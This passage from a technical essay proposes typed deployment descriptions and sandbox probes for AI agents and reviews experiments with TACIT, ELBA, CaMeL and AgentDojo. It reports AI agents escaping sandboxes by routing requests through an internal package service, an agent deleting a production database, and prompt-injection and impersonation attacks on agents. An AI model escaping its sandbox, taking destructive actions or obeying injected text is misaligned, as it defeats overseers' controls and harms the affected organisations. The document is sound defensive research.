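checkSealed(sandbox)
start(sandbox)
```

This works until somebody leaves out the first line. King calls such checks fragile, because nothing later in the program uses their result and the code runs just as well without them. The alternative is to have the test produce something that the next step needs:

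```
probe : Sandbox -> SealedSandbox or an error
start : SealedSandbox -> RunningAgent
```

If only `probe` can create a `SealedSandbox`, nobody can start an agent without running the test. The blog post *Can Rust Make Unsafe AI Agent Actions Unrepresentable?* uses the same technique as ELBA's `Trusted` entries, in Rust. To save a fact to its long-term memory, an agent creates a `ProposedWrite`, but the function that saves facts accepts only an `AdmittedWrite`, which one small module creates after a check. Code inside the module can still create an `AdmittedWrite` without the check, which is a reason to keep the module small.

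A useful probe has to do more than try one web address. It might go through four steps:

1. From inside the sandbox, try to contact a server that the organisation runs outside it, both by name and by numeric address.
2. Ask every service that the sandbox can reach to fetch a page from that server.
3. Look at the outside server to see whether any request arrived.
4. Send a request from an ordinary machine, to confirm that the server was working and would have recorded one.

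The second step covers the route that OpenAI's agents used. Their sandbox had no direct internet access, but it could reach Artifactory, a service that supplies software packages, and the agents got Artifactory to send requests for them. The third step relies on evidence from outside the sandbox, as does the Rust post. Its later version adds a `WitnessedWrite` stage because an agent that wants to save a "company policy" shouldn't be the one to vouch that the text came from the company.

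Anthropic now asks outside testers to attempt escapes, which is a harder test. But passing even this test shows only that the routes someone tried were closed. OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox before its models escaped through flaws that nobody knew about. `ProbedSandbox` would be a more accurate name for the value.

**Expiry.** Test results also go out of date. The Rust post gives the example of a write that Alice had the authority to approve yesterday. She leaves the company today, but the approved write still has the same type. The value that records a test result therefore has to include the time of the test. The launcher has to check that time against the clock at run time and refuse if the test has expired.

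Long tasks need testing during the run as well as at the start. According to Anthropic's September assessment, the runs in which its models attacked real systems each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. If the launcher repeated the probe every 30 minutes and stopped the agent when the probe failed, a gap that opened during the run would last about half an hour, provided the probe could detect it. The longest run would need 68 probes. OpenAI also points out that several unrelated changes, made over days or weeks, can combine to open a gap in an environment that was secure when somebody last checked.

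**The prompt.** King advises programmers not to store the same fact in two places, because the copies can become inconsistent, as Anthropic's prompt and network configuration did. A launcher could keep one record of the exercise's scope and generate the network rules, the prompt, and the monitor's instructions from it. Anthropic's practices for testers also require that the monitor be given the scope.

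For a capability test with a fictional bank as its target, the generated prompt might read: "You should not access the internet. The only system in scope is bank.test." Because this is an instruction, it stays correct even if the seal fails. The target's name can also have a restricted type that accepts only names ending in `.test`. Internet standards reserve these names for testing, so no real company can own one. With this restriction, Claude Opus 4.7's fictional target could not have shared a web address with a real company. However, it makes the test less realistic, since a model that sees `.test` may conclude that nothing it does matters.

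### The inputs of a tool

A tool's inputs are also a small description, but the model fills them in. Anthropic advises mistake-proofing tools and gives an example from an agent it built for SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems. The agent's tools accepted relative file paths such as `src/app.py`, which point to different places depending on the current folder, so the model made mistakes after the agent had moved out of its starting folder. Anthropic changed the tools to require absolute paths such as `/project/src/app.py`, which point to the same place from any folder, and found that the model used them flawlessly.

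Anthropic doesn't give error counts from before and after the change, though it says it spent more time on the agent's tools than on the overall prompt. An absolute path doesn't depend on the current folder, but the model can still give the full path of the wrong file.

The same agent edited files with a tool that relied on rejecting invalid edits. According to Anthropic, the model supplies a piece of existing text and its replacement, and the tool makes the change only if the existing text occurs exactly once in the file. Otherwise the tool returns an error and the model tries again. No input format could replace this check, because the number of times the text occurs depends on the file's contents, just as the state of a sandbox depends on the network around it.

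Tools can also enforce a structure that models follow unreliably when prompted. Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* (2026) describes how the developers of Claude Code tried to get the model to ask users multiple-choice questions. They first added a question field to the tool the model used to present a plan, but asking for a plan and questions together confused the model. They then told it to write its questions in a set format, but it added sentences, left out options or abandoned the format. A dedicated tool for asking questions worked better. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* recommends strict data models for inputs and clear names, such as `user_id` instead of `user`.

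That guide also suggests replacing general tools with specific ones. For example, one tool that finds a free time and schedules a meeting can replace separate tools for listing users, listing events and creating events. Anthropic's reason is that agents work better with fewer, clearer tools. The change could also improve safety, because an agent with only the scheduling tool cannot request everybody's calendar.

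### What the design would have excluded

The incidents described earlier give the design a rough test.

| Incident | Excluded? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's supposedly offline exercises | Yes | A capability test needs a live monitor and a passed probe |
| The UK AI Security Institute's test | Yes | A capability test has no network field |
| OpenAI's break-out | In part | A live monitor was missing, but the flaws in the software were unknown |
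| The empty allow-list | Yes | `none` is a separate value, and a probe would expose a bug in the code behind it |
| Training on the chain of thought | Yes, if the software separates reasoning from output | The reward function's input has no field for reasoning |
| GPT-2's reversed reward | Only with an added test | A number with the wrong sign is still a number |
| The deletion at PocketOS | Probably not | The key was outside the description |

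Anthropic's exercises would have failed for two reasons. The probe would have found the open connection, and before the incidents Anthropic mostly reviewed a sample of evaluation transcripts after the fact, which counts as `afterwards` at best.

Whether the description excludes OpenAI's arrangement, in which models with reduced safeguards could reach Artifactory, depends on what `none` means. The arrangement is excluded if Artifactory counts as a listed site, but allowed as `none` if the designer considers an internal package service part of the sandbox. The incident supports the stricter reading. On July 9, one agent that had gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox tried to reach the internet, and OpenAI's network controls blocked it. It got out only by exploiting Artifactory. OpenAI later removed Artifactory from that environment, and Anthropic's practices for testers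 allow no outside connection except to the model itself. A stricter `none` would have closed the route that the agents took, though perhaps not every route they could have found.

GPT-2's reversed reward needs the same remedy as the sandbox. Training could require a reward function that has passed a test, such as scoring a known good text above a known bad one. A function with its sign reversed would fail the test, and the run would not start.

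PocketOS is the hardest case. Its description would have listed test credentials, and the founder would have believed that was accurate. A probe could search the agent's files for stray keys, but it would also have to determine what each key can do, which even the owner didn't know.

Anyone who writes such rules now already knows about these incidents, so a good score on them is weak evidence that the design would prevent the next incident.

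### Objections

Rules change faster than types, which is probably the most serious practical problem. *Making Illegal States Unrepresentable* observes that elegant representations adapt poorly to small changes in the problem, and that writing a few overlapping rules is much easier than maintaining a structure that happens to allow only valid states.

Suppose the organisation decides that agents with test credentials may no longer use an open network. A checker needs one more rule to enforce this. In the typed description, `Open` can no longer be a choice within `Access`, because `Access` doesn't depend on the credentials. A programmer has to split the ordinary agent into two kinds, one with limited access and a choice of credentials, and one with open access and no credentials. That leaves 13 arrangements. Every program that reads the old format also has to be changed.

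King replies that the compiler finds the places to change, since code that expects the old type no longer compiles. That helps with programs, but not with hundreds of saved files or with agents already running under the old rules.

A compromise is to keep the rules that may change in a checker and make the checker the only code that can create a `Deployment`. King recommends this for properties that are impractical to build into a type. Adding a rule is then easy again, and nobody can launch an agent without passing the check. The drawback is that forbidden combinations can still be written as input, so a mistake in a rule can let one through. It seems sensible to build the stable rules into the structure, such as the rule that every agent has a monitor, and leave the rest to the checker.

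Rules that compensate for a model's weaknesses are likely to change soonest. Claude Code had a to-do list tool, and because the model still forgot its tasks, the program reminded it every five turns. Anthropic found that later models took the reminders as an order to stick to the list even when they should have changed their plan, so it replaced the tool. A rule about production credentials may last longer because it depends more on the value of the data than on the model.

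**A legitimate test may need the internet.** The UK institute deliberately enabled internet access. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*, the institute reported that the model had not escaped its sandbox and said it had found no resulting real-world harm. A format that excludes such tests may limit what researchers can learn about models' behavior online.

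The format can add another kind of deployment for this purpose:

```
  | InternetTest { sites: NonEmpty Site, halt: HaltDrill, approver: Person }
```

A `HaltDrill` has a live monitor, reduced safeguards and no credentials, and adding it brings the number of allowed combinations to 15. Only a successful rehearsal, in which the monitor stopped a run that had left its scope, can create one. This encodes a condition that Anthropic already sets for such tests of its unreleased models. Unlike a general override, the exception removes one restriction and keeps the others. It wouldn't help in an emergency, when nobody has time for a rehearsal. And if designers add an exception for every request, the format will eventually allow most of the original 54 combinations.

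**People write the rules and can get them wrong.** The Rust post concedes that if the checking function is wrong, the language will "very efficiently enforce the wrong rule". The four rules in the example also have a gap. They allow an ordinary agent with test credentials and an open network, as long as a live monitor is attached. If the test database contains a copy of real customer records, a prompt injection on a web page could make the agent send them out before the monitor reacts.

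Organisations have such rules anyway, often only in people's heads. A shared description might have exposed the misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular before the exercises began. A security team can also review the whole description, because fourteen arrangements fit on a page. Someone who reads them one by one will reach the agent with test credentials and an open network, and can ask what is in the test database.

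## Controlled experiments with AI agents

The deployment description with fourteen arrangements has not been implemented. TACIT and ELBA restrict the programs that agents write, and their developers have implemented them and tested them on agents under attack. The tests measured how many attacks succeeded and how much ordinary work the agents still finished. Almost no attacks succeeded, but the loss of ordinary work varied from none to about two-thirds of the tasks in the strictest setup.

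### Secrets with and without a type

Odersky and colleagues built a small software project with a folder of secrets, including API keys and confidential documents. An agent worked on the project through TACIT in one of two modes. In the typed mode, the agent received secrets inside the `Classified` wrapper, which its code can't open. In the untyped mode, it received them as ordinary text, so only the model's training protected them.

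The agent had 12 ordinary tasks, some of which involved secrets, such as summarising a confidential incident report. The researchers paired each task with 10 prompt injections. Some were plain instructions in a code comment. Others described the secrets as harmless test data, faked an error that needed a password to fix, or supplied Scala code that would read the secret files. In 11 further trials, the attack came from the user. Five users asked for the secrets outright, and six posed as somebody with authority, such as an administrator replacing passwords in an emergency. Each model therefore went through 131 trials in each mode. A trial counted as a leak if any secret appeared in the agent's output.

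| Model | Mode | Leaks in 120 injection trials | Leaks in 11 malicious requests | Ordinary tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Typed | 0 | 0 | 99.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Untyped | 0 | 2 | 83.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Typed | 0 | 0 | 90.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Untyped | 3 | 8 | 88.3% |

Types made little difference to injections, because Sonnet resisted all of them without types and MiniMax resisted nearly all. Types mattered more when the user was the attacker. MiniMax leaked secrets in 8 of 11 such trials, and Sonnet still leaked them in 2, despite its stronger safety training.

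Finding no leaks in 262 typed trials is, by itself, compatible with a leak rate of about 1%. The argument for a lower rate depends on the type system, and the trials mainly show that the compiler and library had no obvious flaw. Only leaks in the agent's output counted, so the trials would have missed a secret that escaped through timing.

Sonnet's higher completion rate in the typed mode is weak evidence that types make an agent more useful. The researchers suspect that their setup caused the difference, because in the untyped mode Sonnet often ran out of turns or time and sometimes stopped to warn the user about an injection.

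### What typed programs cost

In an experiment by Odersky and colleagues, agents that wrote Scala for TACIT did slightly better than agents that called the same tools in the usual way. The comparison matters because a harness that requires an unfamiliar programming language could make agents worse at their jobs. On simulated customer service for an airline and a shop, three models all improved with Scala, by 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points. The researchers credit the structured results that the typed functions return and the compiler's error messages.

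On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems, MiniMax M2.5 solved 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% without it, a difference of five problems. Coding agents rely heavily on the shell, which is more awkward to use through TACIT's library.

Compile errors were rare in the customer service tests. Depending on the model and the domain, between 0.32% and 7.93% of the programs needed a retry, and those that did usually needed only one or two. The compiler takes less than a second, so the model accounts for most of the time a retry takes.

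These results show that a typed language need not be a burden, but they don't measure how much a strict policy would hinder an agent. In the customer service tests, TACIT gave the agent typed versions of the ordinary tools, and the agent could still call a function to cancel a reservation.

### CaMeL and AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a widely used benchmark for prompt injection. It gives agents tasks in banking, travel, office work and the messaging program Slack, and plants hostile instructions in the emails, files and web pages they read. CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, was also tested on AgentDojo. TACIT's and ELBA's developers both compare their own systems with CaMeL.

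CaMeL divides the agent between two models. A planner reads the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python before it sees any outside data. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and extracts what the program needs. Its answers go into variables whose contents the planner doesn't see. A custom interpreter runs the program, tracks where every value came from, and checks each tool call against a policy.

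As with the plans that Meijer proposes, CaMeL's design prevents by construction an instruction hidden in an email from adding a step. The instruction can still affect a value, such as the address that the second model extracts, so CaMeL also needs the policy to refuse some attacks at run time. The design also rules out requests like "do whatever the to-do list in this email says", because the planner would have to read the list before it could plan.

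Odersky and colleagues ran TACIT on all of AgentDojo with two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini-high. AgentDojo's scoring counted one of the 1,926 injection trials as a successful attack. In that trial, a user asked o4-mini-high to book a hotel, and the attacker had planted a recommendation for a different hotel in the reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews in full, so the scoring program found the other hotel's name in the answer. The researchers attribute this to the scoring, since the policy allowed public reviews to reach the user. That seems right as far as the types are concerned, though the attacker's advertisement did reach the user.

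CaMeL's published results on the same models also include one successful attack. The two systems' completion rates differed widely in some domains, though TACIT's developers call them comparable. With o4-mini-high, TACIT completed fewer tasks than CaMeL in all four domains, including 52.9% of office tasks to CaMeL's 81.4%. With Gemini, CaMeL completed only 1.4% of travel tasks, while TACIT completed 64.3%. The comparison didn't include an undefended agent, so it doesn't show how many of the attacks would have failed without either defense.

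### When every attack fails without a defence

Zhou and colleagues did include such a control. They ran ELBA and CaMeL on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, with and without information-flow policies, using four models. Their policy for ELBA lowers an agent's privileges whenever it reads untrusted data, so that it can do no more than the source of that data could. The table gives the number of tasks completed, out of 21, without an attack.

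| Model | ELBA, no policy | ELBA, policy | CaMeL, no policy | CaMeL, policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18 | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16 | 9 | 16 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 16 | 10 | 17 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 14 | 8 | 13 | 4 |

Across the four models, policies reduced ELBA's total from 64 tasks to 37, and CaMeL's from 61 to 20. ELBA's advantage with policies may come partly from differences between the policies, because each system enforces its own. ELBA also takes about three times as long as CaMeL, mainly because it calls the model again whenever it has new data to process. Retries after type errors took only 3.4% of its time.

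The 21 tasks and five attacks make 105 pairs. Both systems resisted all 105 with every model, and they did so even with the policies off. The ordinary benchmark therefore couldn't show whether the policies protect anybody. An attack has to clear two hurdles:

P(harm) = P(the model follows the attacker) × P(harm, given that it does)

Training lowers the first factor and a policy is meant to lower the second. If no model ever follows the attacker, even a worthless policy gets a perfect score. A better attacker would expose the difference between a worthless policy and an effective one. Zhou and colleagues point to GPT-Red, an automated attack system from OpenAI that consistently got past the defences of GPT-5.5.

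So they deliberately increased the first factor. ELBA reads outside data through sub-agents, each of which normally receives a task followed by the data. In the modified version, whenever the data contained the marker that begins AgentDojo's direct attacks, the sub-agent received only the data, so the attacker's text became its instructions. Seven runs of the 105 pairs gave 735 attacks per model.

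| Model | Successful attacks, no policy | Successful attacks, policy | Tasks completed, no policy | Tasks completed, policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 310 | 0 | 523 | 351 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 275 | 0 | 557 | 312 |
| GPT-5.4 | 114 | 0 | 558 | 338 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 195 | 0 | 494 | 294 |

The zeros depend on a correction to AgentDojo's scoring, which flagged 29 of the 2,940 runs because the agent had opened a particular web address. The policy permits this if the request carries no private data. Zhou and colleagues read all 29 runs and found no violation. Their explanation is convincing, although they were judging their own system.

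This is much better evidence for the policies than the ordinary test, because the same attacks often succeeded without the policies. It is still not quite the worst case. Even with the attacker's text as their only instructions, the models failed to carry out more than half of the attacks. The attacks were also AgentDojo's standard ones, not written to find a gap in ELBA's policy.

The policy reduced the number of completed tasks by between a third (Opus 4.7) and 44% (Opus 4.8). It blocks harmless tasks that need the same flow of data as an attack. An organisation that lost this much work would probably loosen the policy, or let a person approve the blocked actions.

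ELBA's Slack policy blocks these attacks through LIO's run-time checks, so the results are evidence for refusing unsafe actions, with a proof behind the refusal, rather than for making them inexpressible. ELBA's bibliography agent is a clearer test of inexpressibility, since its programs can't state an invented entry as a trusted one. Zhou and colleagues gave it 100 topics and compared it with an ordinary agent that had a web search tool and wrote the citations itself. The ordinary agent got the authors, year or identifier wrong in 19 of 1,002 citations, and ELBA's agent in none of 925. Part of this difference may come from access to DBLP. A third agent, with a DBLP tool but no types, would have shown how much the types added.

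### Fewer requests for approval

Many agents ask a person for approval before they do anything consequential. A policy could make some of these requests unnecessary, a benefit that completion rates don't capture. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) measured this benefit on AgentDojo by counting the approvals an agent needed on the tasks it completed.

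With o3-mini, an agent that asked for approval of every consequential action needed an average of 48.2 approvals over the whole benchmark. Adding information-flow labels and asking only when an action broke the policy reduced this to 32.4, with no loss of completed tasks. FIDES, which keeps untrusted text in variables, needed 18.8.

The researchers then built Prudentia, a version of FIDES that gives the model the policies so the model can account for them when planning. With o3-mini, Prudentia finished 59.1% of the tasks without asking for approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for the agent that always asked. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% compared with 75.7%).

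Prudentia reduces the number of approvals partly by letting the user endorse an email instead of approving each action it leads to. Suppose a user wants an agent to work through an email that lists ten jobs. Once the agent has read the email, its context is untrusted, and each job needs an approval. Prudentia can instead ask the user to endorse the email, which lets all ten jobs go ahead. But if an attacker has added an eleventh job, a user who endorses the email without checking it carefully approves that job too.

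Kolluri and colleagues ran the experiment without human participants, assuming that a user would approve every request on a task that ended well and stop every action that came from an injection. They acknowledge that people who see too many requests start approving them without reading. Fewer requests might make users more careful with the rest, but the experiment can't show whether they would.

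They also limit their claim to attacks. The policy allows any action the agent chose without influence from untrusted data, even a mistaken one. The PocketOS agent was not under attack when it deleted the database, so such a policy would probably have allowed the deletion without requiring confirmation.

### A model that cannot write an ill-typed program

Constrained decoding prevents a model from writing a bad program, whereas TACIT and ELBA reject the program after the model has written it. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens. At each step, a checker discards any token that could not lead to a valid program, and the model has to choose another. This is the most literal way to make a bad program inexpressible, because the model can never finish writing one.

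*Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He et al., 2025) extended the technique from grammar to types. In one example, a program is passing a number, `num`, to a function that needs text. Without the type checker, CodeLlama 34B continued with a comma, which causes a type error, but with the checker on it continued with `.toString()`, which converts the number to text. Across six models and two sets of short TypeScript exercises, the method more than halved compile errors, while enforcing grammar alone would have removed less than a tenth of them. The share of programs that worked correctly rose by only 3.5% in relative terms when the models wrote code from a description, and generation took 39% to 52% longer.

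The result depends on which programs the checker is applied to. The checker supports only part of TypeScript, so Mündler and colleagues kept every program that compiled without help and regenerated only the failures under constraint, to imitate a checker for the whole language. When Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) ran the same checker on every program from the start, in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, the benefit reversed, and unconstrained models wrote more working programs in nearly every configuration. On one set of exercises, 82.3% of the programs from Qwen2.5 32B at its least random setting worked without the constraint, compared with 72.3% with it.

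Constrained decoding can fail because what a format permits differs from what is actually acceptable. One model started to write a call to `isPalindrome`, a function to be defined further down, which TypeScript allows but the checker doesn't. After writing `is`, the model could continue only with the name of an existing function, so it wrote `isNaN`, which tests whether something is not a number. The program compiled but did the wrong thing. In other runs, the model repeated itself until it ran out of time. Of the 4,231 compiling programs that one model wrote without constraints, the checker would have rejected 982. *Learning to Guarantee Type Correctness in Code Generation through Type-Guided Program Synthesis* (2025) had already warned that constrained decoding excludes ill-typed programs without helping the model choose among well-typed ones, and may even make that choice worse.

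The gap can be narrowed by changing either the model or the checker. Biagiola and colleagues trained two models to write programs that the checker accepts, which brought the constrained and unconstrained results closer together. They also tested a checker with no gap, for TOML, a simple configuration file format. With that checker, the constraint improved performance by 2.5% for a large model and by up to 54% for a small one. When they removed features from the checker, performance fell by as much as 97%.

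The TOML result is the closest to deployment descriptions. A format with fourteen arrangements is small enough for a complete checker, so a model that writes in it can avoid the gap in TypeScript. But a problem like the `isNaN` error could still occur. If an agent needed to describe a test that requires the internet and the format had no such test, constrained decoding would steer it to another valid arrangement, perhaps an ordinary agent with open access, without raising an error. A parser that stopped with an error message would at least show that the request didn't fit the format.

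Compilers can also reduce errors in stricter languages. In *TreeCoder* (2025), checking partial programs with a standard Rust tool raised the share of programs that compiled from 63.8% to 88.3%. However, constrained decoding requires access to the model's choice of each token, which vendors of closed models don't usually provide. It also requires a checker that can handle unfinished programs, and the compiler-related part of Rust alone has more than 600,000 lines of code.

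For these reasons, several of the researchers behind the 2025 method have since taken another route. *Generative Compilation* (Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues, 2026) fills in the missing parts of an unfinished Rust program with placeholders, runs the ordinary compiler on it, and shows the model any error while it is still writing. Across seven models, this led to fewer compile errors and more working programs in most tests than waiting for the finished file. The method goes back to rejecting invalid code instead of making it impossible to write, but it does so early and explains the error. The explanation seems to help models more than making the error impossible would.

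### No operators in the experiments

Apart from the re-test of type-constrained decoding, these experiments are mostly developers' tests of their own systems. In that re-test, a different but reasonable procedure turned a gain into a loss, which shows why outside checks matter. Results for CaMeL also vary. Its developers' figures for Slack are 48.6% and 68.6% of tasks, depending on the model, while Zhou and colleagues got between 19% and 29% with policies on. Both sets of figures could be right, because the models differ and the policy settings may too.

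Researchers also wrote the policies already knowing which folder in the benchmark held the secrets, which tools could send data out, and which sources to distrust. TACIT's perfect score depends on someone having marked the right folder as classified. In a company, a deployer would have to do this alongside other work.

All of these experiments study an agent inside a deployment that experts have configured correctly, rather than a deployer choosing settings, so they provide little evidence about whether a stricter format would prevent the mistakes in the incident reports. A direct test would give deployers the same jobs and randomly assign them to a format with a checker or a format without the unsafe values. Researchers would need to measure the settings that agents actually run with, however the agents were started. If they counted only the descriptions that people submit, the stricter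 format would appear safer by definition, even if half the participants had given up on it and started their agents with a script.

Such a trial would be large but possible. If 10% of deployers ended up with an unsafe agent under one format and 5% under the other, researchers would need about 430 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Agents now write some configurations, so researchers could also run the trial with models as the deployers, which would be far cheaper. They could give a model a deadline, a slow monitor and a choice of formats, and record how often it launches an unmonitored agent.

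## Records from deployed software: languages, cloud settings and configuration errors

Without such a trial, the closest thing to a large test is a change in how Google writes Android, its phone operating system. Around 2019, Android's developers began to favor programming languages that prevent the most common kind of dangerous mistake, and Google has published vulnerability figures since. The records for web applications, cloud storage and server settings are less extensive but more relevant to deployers, whose work is more like choosing a storage setting than writing a Bluetooth driver.

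### Memory errors in Android

A memory error happens when a program uses memory it shouldn't, for example by reading a block it has already released or writing past the end of one. Attackers can often use such an error to take over the program. C and C++ compilers accept code with these errors. Rust's compiler tracks which variable owns each block and rejects any program that might use a block after its release. Rust mostly prevents writes past the end of a block with a run-time check that stops the program. The Android record is therefore evidence for a mixture of inexpressibility and refusal.

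The figures below come from Google (2022), Google (2024) and Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*.

| Year | Memory errors as a share of Android vulnerabilities | Number of memory errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 76% | 223 |
| 2022 | 36% | 85 |
| 2024 | 24% | 36 (projected from 27 by September) |
| 2025 | Below 20% | – |

The share of vulnerabilities caused by memory errors exaggerates the early improvement, because the first two rows imply that other vulnerabilities rose from about 70 in 2019 to about 150 in 2022. If that number had stayed at 70, memory errors would still have made up 55% of the total in 2022. The number of memory errors is a better measure, and it fell by 84% in five years. Memory errors also matter more than their share suggests, because they accounted for 86% of the critical vulnerabilities in 2022.

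However, vulnerability counts depend on how hard people search and when fixes come out. *Android's October 2026 Updates Patch 25 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) and *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) show how much monthly totals can vary.

Most of Android's code was still in unsafe languages in 2024, but Google attributes the drop in vulnerabilities to the age of that code. People gradually find and fix the vulnerabilities in old code. If a vulnerability lasts λ years on average, the number per line after *t* years is proportional to e^(−*t*/λ). With λ = 2.5, new code has e² ≈ 7.4 times as many vulnerabilities per line as five-year-old code. Once most new code is in a safe language, the total falls even if nobody rewrites the old code.

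In the same years, Google also added a hardened memory allocator, which makes many memory errors harder to exploit, new error detectors and more automated testing. In 2022 it acknowledged that correlation doesn't necessarily mean causation, but argued that other projects with these tools had seen no such shift. The argument is reasonable, though Google gave no figures for those projects.

### Rust and C++ side by side

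Vander Stoep also compares the languages directly. Google has found one potential memory vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines, compared with a historical rate of about 1,000 per million in its C and C++ code. A rate based on one case is uncertain, but even the upper end of its 95% confidence interval is only about 1.1 per million. Undiscovered errors are a bigger uncertainty, because people have been searching the C and C++ code for longer. If only a tenth of the Rust errors have been found, the true rate is 2 per million, still 500 times lower than the C and C++ rate.

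The one case was in CrabbyAVIF, an image decoder, and Google fixed it before release. The bug could have let a program write past the end of a block of memory, but the hardened allocator surrounds large blocks with inaccessible memory, so the program would have crashed instead of letting an attacker in. Google concluded that it still needs such safeguards in addition to the language's own protections.

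Rust's strictness doesn't seem to have slowed programmers down. Compared with C++ changes of similar size, Rust changes need about 20% fewer revisions and spend about 25% less time in review. Google also withdraws accepted medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. The comparison covers only Android's own developers, many of whom write both languages. But nobody assigned the work at random, and a change to a newer component probably has less old behavior to break. Skill may also affect the comparison, since Google suspects that growing expertise explains why Rust reviews became so much faster between 2023 and 2024.

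Google has since extended Rust to older and more difficult code. *Bringing Rust to the Pixel Baseband* describes the first use of a memory-safe language in a Pixel phone's modem, where Rust code reads replies from DNS, the internet's address system. The rest of the modem's software is still mostly in memory-unsafe languages, and the Rust code passes its results to existing C functions. The new code at first made the modem slower and less power-efficient, because the build process had replaced the modem's optimised memory functions with generic ones. Google also used AI to help rewrite giflib, an old image library, in Rust. According to InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026), the new version was as fast as the old one, but the AI's translation needed human oversight.

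### Queries that raw text cannot become

Google calls its general approach Safe Coding, which means building safety rules into languages, libraries and analysis tools. An earlier target was injection, in which a program mistakes an attacker's text for code. Suppose a website builds a database query like this:

`"SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"`

When a program pastes a visitor's name into a database query, a visitor who enters `' OR '1'='1` as the name turns the query into a request for every user's record. *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (Adkins, Beyer, Blankinship and colleagues, 2020) describes a Google library whose query function accepts only a `TrustedSqlString`, which programmers can normally build only from text in the program's source code. The program sends the visitor's name to the database separately, as a value, so the name can't alter the query. ELBA's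 `Trusted` citations work the same way.

A similar type, `SafeHtml`, protects web pages against cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's text runs as code in another visitor's browser. The library converts raw text into a form that the browser displays instead of running. Kern (2014) reported in *Securing the Tangled Web* that these bugs became much rarer in several large Google applications that had adopted the approach. Google cites "remarkable success" in eliminating them but gives no counts, so this record is harder for outsiders to check than Android's.

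Prompt injection resembles database injection, but the same remedy doesn't directly apply, because a language model reads instructions and data as one stream of text, whereas a database keeps the query and the values apart. No type can make the model treat the data only as data. Safe Coding can still protect the database behind an agent if the agent's tools accept only trusted queries.

### A safer default for cloud storage

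Amazon's storage service, S3, keeps customers' files in containers called buckets. For years, companies exposed private files by accidentally making buckets public. In April 2023, Amazon began to block public access by default on every new bucket, however the customer creates it. An owner can still make a bucket public but has to turn off the block first, so the unsafe setting is still expressible but harder to reach by accident.

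The monitoring company Datadog found in its *State of Cloud Security* (2024) that the block was in force on 79% of the buckets it examined, up from 73% a year earlier, and attributed the rise partly to Amazon's new default. But the share of buckets that were effectively public barely changed, from 1.5% to 1.48%. The default didn't change existing buckets, and some owners make a bucket public deliberately, for instance to host a website. The settings don't record which owners meant to publish their files, so these figures can't show how many accidents the default prevented.

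Android's C++ code gets safer with age because people keep finding and fixing its bugs, but a public storage bucket can stay public for years because it still works. Unsafe settings in old deployment descriptions can persist for the same reason.

### Values that are legal but wrong

Many configuration errors are legal values that an ordinary format check would miss. *An Empirical Study on Configuration Errors in Commercial and Open Source Systems* (Yin, Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2011) examined 546 cases from a commercial storage system and four open-source systems. Mistakes in setting parameters caused 70.0% to 85.5% of the cases, depending on the system. In 38.1% to 53.7% of those mistakes, the value broke a rule, so a checker could have caught it. The other 46.3% to 61.9% were legal values that didn't do what the user wanted. Multiplying the two ranges suggests that such values caused roughly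 a third to a half of all the errors.

A stricter format could make some of these values illegal, since the designer decides what is legal. For example, 12.2% to 29.7% of the parameter mistakes involved two settings that were inconsistent with each other, the kind of error that the fourteen-arrangement description excludes. But no format can detect that a deployer has entered the address of the wrong server. Between 21.7% and 57.3% of the cases also involved settings outside the system under study, some of them on other machines, like the open connection in Anthropic's supposedly offline tests.

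The study probably missed two kinds of error. If a program rejected a typo with a clear message, the user could fix it without contacting support, so the error left no record. Unsafe settings that broke nothing are also likely to be missing, because nobody had a failure to report. For example, giving an agent too many permissions usually doesn't stop it from doing its job.

*Do Not Blame Users for Misconfigurations* (Xu, Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2013) puts much of the responsibility on developers. Its tool, SPEX, infers what each setting requires from a program's source code, then tests how the program reacts to values that break those requirements. SPEX found 743 bad reactions, such as crashes and silent failures, in seven systems. Squid, a program that relays web traffic, silently treated `yes` as "off" because it recognised only certain words for "on". If an agent framework read `monitor: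 yes` the same way, the deployer would wrongly believe that the agent had a monitor.

*Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook* (Tang, Kooburat, Venkatachalam and colleagues, 2015) describes a system in which engineers write settings as programs. A compiler checks the settings against a declared structure and runs validators, a colleague reviews the change, and the system tries it on a few servers first. Configuration problems still caused serious incidents. Over three months, 42% of these came from common mistakes, 36% from subtle ones, such as settings that failed only under heavy load, and 22% from valid changes that exposed a bug in other code. At least the last group could not have been prevented by any configuration format, because the settings were correct.

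### How often programmers use the escape hatch

Rust lets a programmer mark a block of code `unsafe` and, inside it, do five things that the compiler can't verify, such as following a raw memory address or calling an unsafe function. The compiler's other checks still apply. An operating system written in Rust needs `unsafe` to work with hardware and C code.

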